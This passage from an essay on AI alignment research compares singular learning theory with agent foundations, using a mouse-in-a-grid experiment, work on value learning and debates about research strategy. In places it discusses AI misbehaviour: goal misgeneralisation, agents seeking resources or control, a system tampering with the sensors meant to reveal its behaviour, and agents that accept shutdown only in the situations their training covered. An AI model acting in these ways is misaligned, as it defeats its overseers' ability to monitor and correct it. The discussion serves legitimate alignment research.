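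The theorem requires that no episode can receive more reward than the best policy would expect from the same starting point, which rules out luck. For example, if the only choice is a coin toss that gives a reward of 1 or 0, the best expected reward is 0.5, but half of the episodes receive 1. Deterministic environments meet the requirement as long as the model can represent an optimal policy. Policies that are only the best in their neighbourhood need a further condition, which has to be checked case by case. These policies matter most for safety, since a policy with the wrong goal would normally be one of them.

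One experiment tested the theory's predictions on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in a random square in 60% of training episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The behaviour of the network controlling the mouse typically went through three phases. The local learning coefficients (LLCs) are averages over 25 training runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | LLC |
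|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

In the illustrated run, regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose at each phase change, as in the toy model of superposition. The experiment did not sample the posterior for different amounts of experience, so it shows the expected pattern in training but not a Bayesian transition. With some settings, the network skipped phase 2. During phase 3 the LLC gradually fell, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

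If training had stopped in phase 2, the designers would have had a mouse that sought the corner when they wanted one that sought the cheese. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new situations pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It is also close to Demski and Garrabrant's worry that a search for good solutions might find an optimiser with goals of its own. But most researchers in agent foundations would want to know what it means for the mouse to have a goal. The theory does not answer that question, since it ranks policies by regret and complexity, and "seeking the corner" is an observer's description of one of those policies.

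The researchers also speculate about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources or control. An agent trained on many tasks might find it simpler to acquire resources every time than to learn a separate strategy for each task. The posterior could then favour the resource-acquiring policy even if its regret was higher. *Simple versus Short* gives another possible reason. An agent that controls its surroundings can make its own mistakes less harmful, which is a form of error correction and might lower λ. Neither idea has experimental support, but both seem testable in small environments by comparing the LLC of a policy that first secures resources with that of a policy that does not.

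All these learners remain outside the world they learn about. The mouse's network is outside the grid, just as Alexei is outside his video game. The result that prediction error is about λ/n also assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, which Emmy cannot do because she is smaller than her world. Watanabe's free energy formula can still hold without that assumption, in which case it describes which approximation a learner prefers. The formula does not cover a learner that has to predict its own body and future choices as part of the world.

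### Concepts and values

SLT researchers hope that the structures inside a trained network correspond to real patterns in the world. If they do, different systems that learn about the same world should form similar concepts, and people would have a better chance of finding their own concepts in a machine. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that John Wentworth holds a related view, and cite evidence for and against different models forming similar structures. They also quote Watanabe's warning that parameters in a singular model have no unique role, so inspecting them cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

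AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers Wentworth's plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, with examples ranging from bacteria to financial markets. His update to *The Plan* (2025) keeps the same outline. He wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, find a good target for alignment among the AI's own concepts, and redirect the AI's search towards it. Murfet told Filan that Wentworth had written about how SLT relates to the parts of alignment he cares about.

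Wentworth's closest parallel with SLT is in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* (2025), which does not use the theory. Most facts about a gas's distant future depend on details of its particles' current positions that are too small for anyone to measure. Its energy doesn't depend on those details, so even a superintelligence would have to describe the gas in terms of energy. Wentworth contrasts quantities like energy with a random function of a million bits. Someone who knows all but 50 of the bits still knows almost nothing about the output. Since some details are always missing, he suggests that useful concepts come from the rare functions that don't depend much on most of their inputs.

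Wentworth's functions are insensitive to details of the world, whereas degeneracy is insensitivity to a model's parameters. For example, in the model y = ax₁ + bx₂, the solution with b = 0 does not depend on the input x₂. But changing b still changes the output, so b is not a free parameter, and λ is 1 whether or not the solution uses x₂. In a deeper network, if the output does not depend on an input, other weights may become free, so the two kinds of insensitivity may often occur together, but this would have to be proved for a particular kind of model.

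Wentworth's own idea also needs more work. A commenter described a world in which an even number of coins turn over at each step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, yet nobody can determine it without looking at every coin. So a quantity can be conserved, as energy is, and still be extremely sensitive.

For the diamond-making machine in question 6, susceptibilities might show which parts of a network respond to text about diamonds. They would not determine what should count as a diamond once the machine's model of physics differed from its programmers'. Determining that requires translating between two models of the world, and SLT has so far described only one model at a time.

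Garrett Baker's 2023 plan for value learning would compare two learners, a human brain and an AI. He discussed it with the forum user kave in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*. He started from Vanessa Kosoy's point that if the reward is aligned with what people want, a limit on an agent's regret is to some extent a guarantee of alignment. Baker liked this goal, but he wanted to reach it by developing a theory of the form in which human values exist, and testing that theory against real systems throughout.

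The plan was to extend SLT to reinforcement learning, then apply it to brains, which Baker thought were almost certainly singular. With a good enough model of how brains develop, the theory might show how experience produces values. Researchers could then look for conditions under which an AI would develop values in the same form, and prove a limit on how far the two sets of values could differ.

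To explain why the form matters, Baker gave an example that he did not think was true. In it, brains tend to represent how things feel and transformers how things look, so a transformer rewarded for making others happy might learn to value cheerful text instead of happy people. kave wondered whether the AI would have to model its creators' values as theirs, or could just come to have the same values. Baker suspected the second would be easier.

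The 2026 extension to reinforcement learning delivers the plan's first stage, but only under the conditions described above. The later stages need a mathematical account of what a value is inside a brain or a network, and the free energy formula does not provide one. Baker doubted that SLT would still work once an AI could reflect on its values and manipulate its own training, so he wanted the guarantee to take hold early and survive any later training.

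### Why four questions have no counterpart

SLT assumes away the problem of logical uncertainty. The posterior weight of a parameter setting depends on the exact probability that the setting gives to the data, and the theory treats that probability as known, however long it would take to compute. Someone could train a network to guess whether mathematical statements are true and measure its LLC, but this would describe the complexity of the network's method, not the probabilities that a reasoner with limited time ought to assign.

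In decision theory, the difficulty is choosing what to maximise, and SLT can be applied only after that choice is made. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, let each player get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a policy cooperates with probability p. If we treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed, the expected payoff always falls as p rises, so the best policy is to defect. If the opponent is a copy that also cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which rises steadily to 3 at p = 1, so the best policy is to cooperate.

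Each way of counting defines a different regret function, and decision theories disagree about which one is right. The reinforcement learning theorem assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not directly to its parameters, so it does not cover a game against a copy of the agent. Extending the theorem to such games would show which policies a learner favours under each regret function, but not which function a rational agent should use.

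For tiling, SLT would have to describe an agent's trust in its successor. It has posteriors over parameters, but no way to represent an agent that reasons about another agent or about its own reasoning. A theorem from SLT could help human researchers trust a machine, but the obstacle from Löb's theorem appears when the machine has to establish the same kind of trust using its own proof system. A machine that redesigns itself may also change the model, data and reward, which SLT takes as fixed. Baker's hope that good values might survive further training is related to tiling, but it concerns what training does to a system rather than what the system can justify.

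For corrigibility, the unsolved task is to find preferences that solve the shutdown problem. SLT can be used to analyse whatever reward the designers supply, but not to correct a bad one. If someone did find suitable preferences and built a reward from them, SLT might help predict whether training would produce an agent with those preferences or a simpler one that cooperated with shutdown only in the situations its training had covered.

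## Whether the work continued agent foundations or replaced it

SLT could have continued agent foundations in its final aim, its research question, its method, or its people and funding, and the answer is different for each.

The final aim carried over best. Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to know why a superintelligent system should behave well in situations nobody had tested. Resolution aims to gain the same kind of knowledge before anyone trains such a system.

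The research question changed from what a trustworthy agent would be like and how it should reason, in agent foundations, to what a particular learner will learn from particular data, in SLT. Four of the six numbered questions have no counterpart in SLT.

The method changed in part. Both programmes prove theorems, but Timaeus built its programme on measuring neural networks, while agent foundations researchers ran hardly any experiments.

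Most of the people and money were new. None of the 19 early participants is known to have left agent foundations for SLT, and Jaan Tallinn's fund continued to support both.

The dispute is therefore mainly about the research question. SLT may offer a better approach to the original problem, replace it with an easier one, or address a different part of the same task.

### The case for continuation

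Daniel Murfet and Garrett Baker come closest to arguing that SLT continues agent foundations. Murfet restated Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" as a claim about how deeply training embeds different patterns in a network. Baker wanted to prove a limit on how far a machine's values could differ from human ones.

Their best argument is that real AI systems get their goals by learning. Even with a perfect theory of the ideal agent, designers would not know whether training had produced one. To find out, they would need a theory of how training data determine behaviour in new situations, which is what SLT researchers are trying to build. Resolution's founders write that a very complete theory of deep learning would make certain alignment problems trivial, because developers could rule out some outcomes from the training data and optimisation process alone. They do not expect to get a theory that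 complete.

One weakness is that developers can't rule out bad outcomes until they have specified which outcomes are bad, and much of agent foundations is an attempt to do so. Another is that the shared aim is broad. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) labels many research programmes with the classic alignment problems they address. Developmental interpretability has one label, that goals may generalise wrongly to new situations. Agent foundations has that label too, along with the difficulty of specifying values and of making an agent corrigible. But more than twenty other entries also have the label about goals, including work on filtering training data. Sharing this problem is therefore not enough to make SLT a continuation of agent foundations, because much of AI safety shares it too.

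### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, makes the best-known argument that the field swapped hard questions for easy ones. He compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He offers two explanations for why they do this.

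One factor is selection, which over time fills the field with people whose work produces tangible results. For example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers are misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Bob is clearly making progress on something, but it is very hard to tell whether it matters for human survival.

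The other explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol is also studying latent knowledge, and realises that a system might tamper with the sensors meant to reveal its behaviour. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, so there would be no feedback to learn from. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, for example that the easier version will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

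Wentworth mostly assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones. He refers readers to a series of his own posts for the argument, and to an essay by Soares, then at MIRI, on why he thinks existing research proposals neglect the sharp left turn. Wentworth also concedes that the selection process he describes would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones.

He did not aim this at SLT. He thinks physicists tend to see ways to approach the hard problems when others see none, and he names the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a group that was making progress. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and give them a community mostly separate from the rest of the field. By then, Timaeus had been recruiting mathematicians and physicists for over a year.

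His selection model still fits parts of Timaeus's history fairly well. Adam Gleave gave money because the team had produced a lot quickly, though he said he could not judge whether the theory would work. Baker dropped SLT when his own measurements came out badly, and returned after someone else got very good ones. In both cases a visible result mattered more than an argument that the work would solve the main problem. The flinching model fits less well. Murfet started from mathematics he already knew, but he had not been working on a harder alignment problem that he could turn away from.

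Both later reviewers of Wentworth's post object to his standard. One thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer adds that most work in many fields is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. According to the same review, the ILIAD crowd disagreed about the post, with Vanessa Kosoy liking it and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel complaining that Wentworth had not tried to understand the work he was criticising.

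The other reviewer found the diagnosis insightful but thought that people with good research taste can do great alignment work just by following their curiosity. Gillen also defends curiosity, but as a way to keep researchers working on the deepest confusions.

### A problem that may not be mathematical

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, has a more sweeping objection. In the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone recalled that in about 2012 to 2014 MIRI used to tell people that alignment looks like a programming problem but is more of a mathematical one. Benson-Tilsen, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, added that it looks mathematical but is more of a philosophical problem. He thinks a "core theory of mind" is missing, and that people would have to develop it partly by introspection.

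He doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, few people will keep working on a hard question for years, stay willing to revise even their basic assumptions, and still make cumulative progress. He offered possible reasons, including overconfidence, a lack of intelligence, and his own delusion.

If he is right, researchers began to neglect the harder question when MIRI turned alignment into problems for mathematicians, years before anyone applied SLT to alignment. He is pessimistic about both programmes, and estimated that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still fall far short of a solution. Wentworth's remedy of recruiting physicists would not help much either, unless they were willing to do philosophy.

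Benson-Tilsen has also objected to SLT specifically, arguing that it describes a mind at too low a level. A calculator's transistors determine every answer it gives, but someone who studied only the transistors would learn very little about arithmetic. A critic asked whether the same reasoning would rule out genes as an explanation of why children resemble their parents. That seems a fair question, since biologists needed to understand both the genes and the features they affect.

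Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that there is reason to hope for a higher-level theory of alignment. He thinks such a theory might not need the details of a network's architecture, just as physicists can describe a steel beam without describing its atoms.

SLT's results give some support to both views. Susceptibilities identified the induction circuit in a small language model without any information about what its parts did, so low-level measurements can reveal units with a recognisable function. But those units perform simple operations, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and are far from being beliefs or goals. In the experiment with parentheses, the researchers had to supply the descriptions "checks nesting" and "counts" themselves.

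The vagueness of the hard problems doesn't discourage everyone. A commenter on *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025) was more excited about contributing to alignment research because people described the problem as hard in this way. This is only one person, but it suggests Benson-Tilsen may be too pessimistic about newcomers.

### Knobs and settings

Resolution's founders take a third position. They write that Timaeus's work might show developers where they can best influence a model ("the knobs") but not how the model should behave ("the settings for those knobs").

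In the experiment with parentheses, changing the mix of training strings made models more likely to check nesting or more likely to count, and it was obvious which rule was correct. In the shutdown problem, however, developers would not know which preferences to give a network even if they had complete control over what it learned.

The founders expect the settings to come from scalable oversight. They do not describe this division of labour between SLT and agent foundations, though it looks natural.

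Irving gave agent foundations a less definite role when 80,000 Hours asked which techniques he would bet on. He named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. He said agent foundations helps people think about parts of that combination, because its researchers study how systems behave in the limit and how a model might reason about itself. Resolution could learn from the results how to do the other parts, or the results could "replace them in some way", which is the reverse of the replacement the critics describe.

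### Is the harder question necessary?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether alignment needs answers to both questions or whether either would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that work on SLT has a 50% chance of answering its question in time, that work on agent foundations has a 1% chance, and that the two are independent. The table shows the chance of solving alignment and how it changes when extra work raises one of those figures by one percentage point.

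| | Before | SLT raised to 51% | Agent foundations raised to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers needed | 0.5% | 0.51% | 1% |
| Either answer enough | 50.5% | 51.49% | 51% |

If both answers are needed, the extra point for agent foundations doubles the overall chance, while the extra point for SLT barely raises it. Work on agent foundations is then the better choice as long as the same effort produces more than a fiftieth as much progress there as it does on SLT. If either answer is enough, the extra point raises the overall chance about twice as much when it goes to SLT.

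Gillen is close to the first view. He writes that "fundamental changes in how we understand minds are necessary" before people can build superintelligence safely. Irving is closer to the second. He told 80,000 Hours that Resolution does not need all its bets to succeed, and that important insights from even one area could be enough. The founders' launch post falls between the two, since they hope that partial success in one area can fill a gap left by partial success in another.

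The argument for the harder question also assumes that effort will produce some progress on it, which may not be true of an ill-defined problem. The commenter who made this objection in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* compared agent foundations with computability theory, where most problems are intractable and researchers advance by working where there is enough structure. On this view, researchers should restate the problems in a solvable form without losing what made them relevant to AI. Irving is more hopeful about definitions. He pointed out that alignment research is at most about 25 years old and that people have explored only a few approaches, so better core concepts might be fairly easy to find.

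Effort can also produce good mathematics that has drifted away from the original problem, because a proof doesn't show that its definitions are the right ones. Experiments have corrected SLT researchers several times. For example, learning coefficients sometimes fell when the theory suggested they should rise, and one of the two patterning datasets worked for the wrong reason. Agent foundations has few corrections of this kind. But a programme that depends on experiments will tend to choose questions it can test on the available models, even when other questions matter more.

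### What the record supports

The three positions lead to different expectations about what researchers would say and do.

| Evidence | If SLT continued agent foundations | If SLT replaced it | If they are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | SLT researchers set out to answer the older questions | Their goals shrink to what they can measure | Each side names a gap that the other could fill |
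| Publications | The same people publish on both | Agent foundations papers dry up | Separate papers, and eventually joint ones |
| Careers | Agent foundations researchers take up SLT | They leave, or newcomers choose SLT instead | Each programme keeps its own specialists |
| Organisation | One team | No agent foundations team | Two teams that use each other's results |

The stated goals only modestly support the view that the work continued agent foundations. In 2023 the founders of developmental interpretability wanted to find the transitions in which dangerous structures form, and by 2025 Timaeus's targets were mostly about data, measurement and tests. These goals are narrower than MIRI's, but they were not scaled down from something larger, because the programme had never promised to answer MIRI's questions. Baker's plan for value learning was more ambitious, but it was one person's plan.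 Resolution's stated aim is closer to MIRI's, but SLT is only one of the ways the organisation hopes to achieve it.

The publications suggest that the work neither continued agent foundations nor replaced it. Arb Research's review lists developmental interpretability under interpretability and agent foundations under theory. Papers from Timaeus and its collaborators appear under five headings, all concerned with training data or the inside of networks, and none of those headings is under theory. No researcher named under developmental interpretability is also named under agent foundations or under the separate entries for tiling, natural abstractions and Kosoy's agenda. A few papers do connect the two fields, such as *Programs as Singularities*, which the review lists under developmental interpretability.

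Work on agent foundations had not stopped either. The review lists ten outputs under that heading for 2025, ten for natural abstractions, six for Kosoy's agenda and four for tiling, compared with 14 for developmental interpretability. These counts are rough because they mix papers with forum posts, and the reviewers say they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

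SLT is hard to blame for the decline at MIRI, because MIRI had already reduced its support for research by 2021, two years before Timaeus launched.

A subtler version of the replacement argument is that SLT drew newcomers who would otherwise have chosen agent foundations. The two people who described their decisions most fully do not fit this. Murfet respected the foundational work but saw no way to apply what he knew to it, and Baker expected MIRI's approach to take too long. But they are only two people, and these records would not identify someone who would have joined agent foundations but chose SLT instead. By 2026, at least, people were also suggesting alternatives to SLT to mathematicians. Commenters on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recommended ARC, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, and Kosoy's agenda as well as Resolution.

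### Two teams in one organisation

Resolution's agent foundations team is the clearest evidence that SLT did not replace agent foundations. There would have been little reason to form a team "in the spirit of" MIRI's if SLT had taken over the older questions or if everyone had given up on them. The team's members evidently think the questions are still open and need direct work.

The separation is much weaker evidence that the two subjects are largely unrelated, because Resolution's policy is to give each research area its own director. Learning theory and scalable oversight are also separate areas, although the founders think that each needs the other. The separation also doesn't show that Resolution considers the two programmes equally important, because the choice of areas depended partly on which research directors were willing to join.

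It does not yet support the complement view either. The founders' main evidence that different areas help one another comes from Timaeus's work with the UK AI Security Institute, not from work with agent foundations researchers. The only specific reason Gillen gave for joining was access to automation, and none of the team's three projects mentions SLT.

Joint results would be better evidence. For example, the team's project on concepts might predict which concepts a network should form from certain data, and researchers could use susceptibilities to check the prediction. Or its work on trust might identify a property that a safe successor needs, and researchers could use patterning to try to produce that property in a small model. In either case, agent foundations would contribute something that SLT lacks, and researchers could use SLT to test ideas from agent foundations, which have rarely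 been tested.
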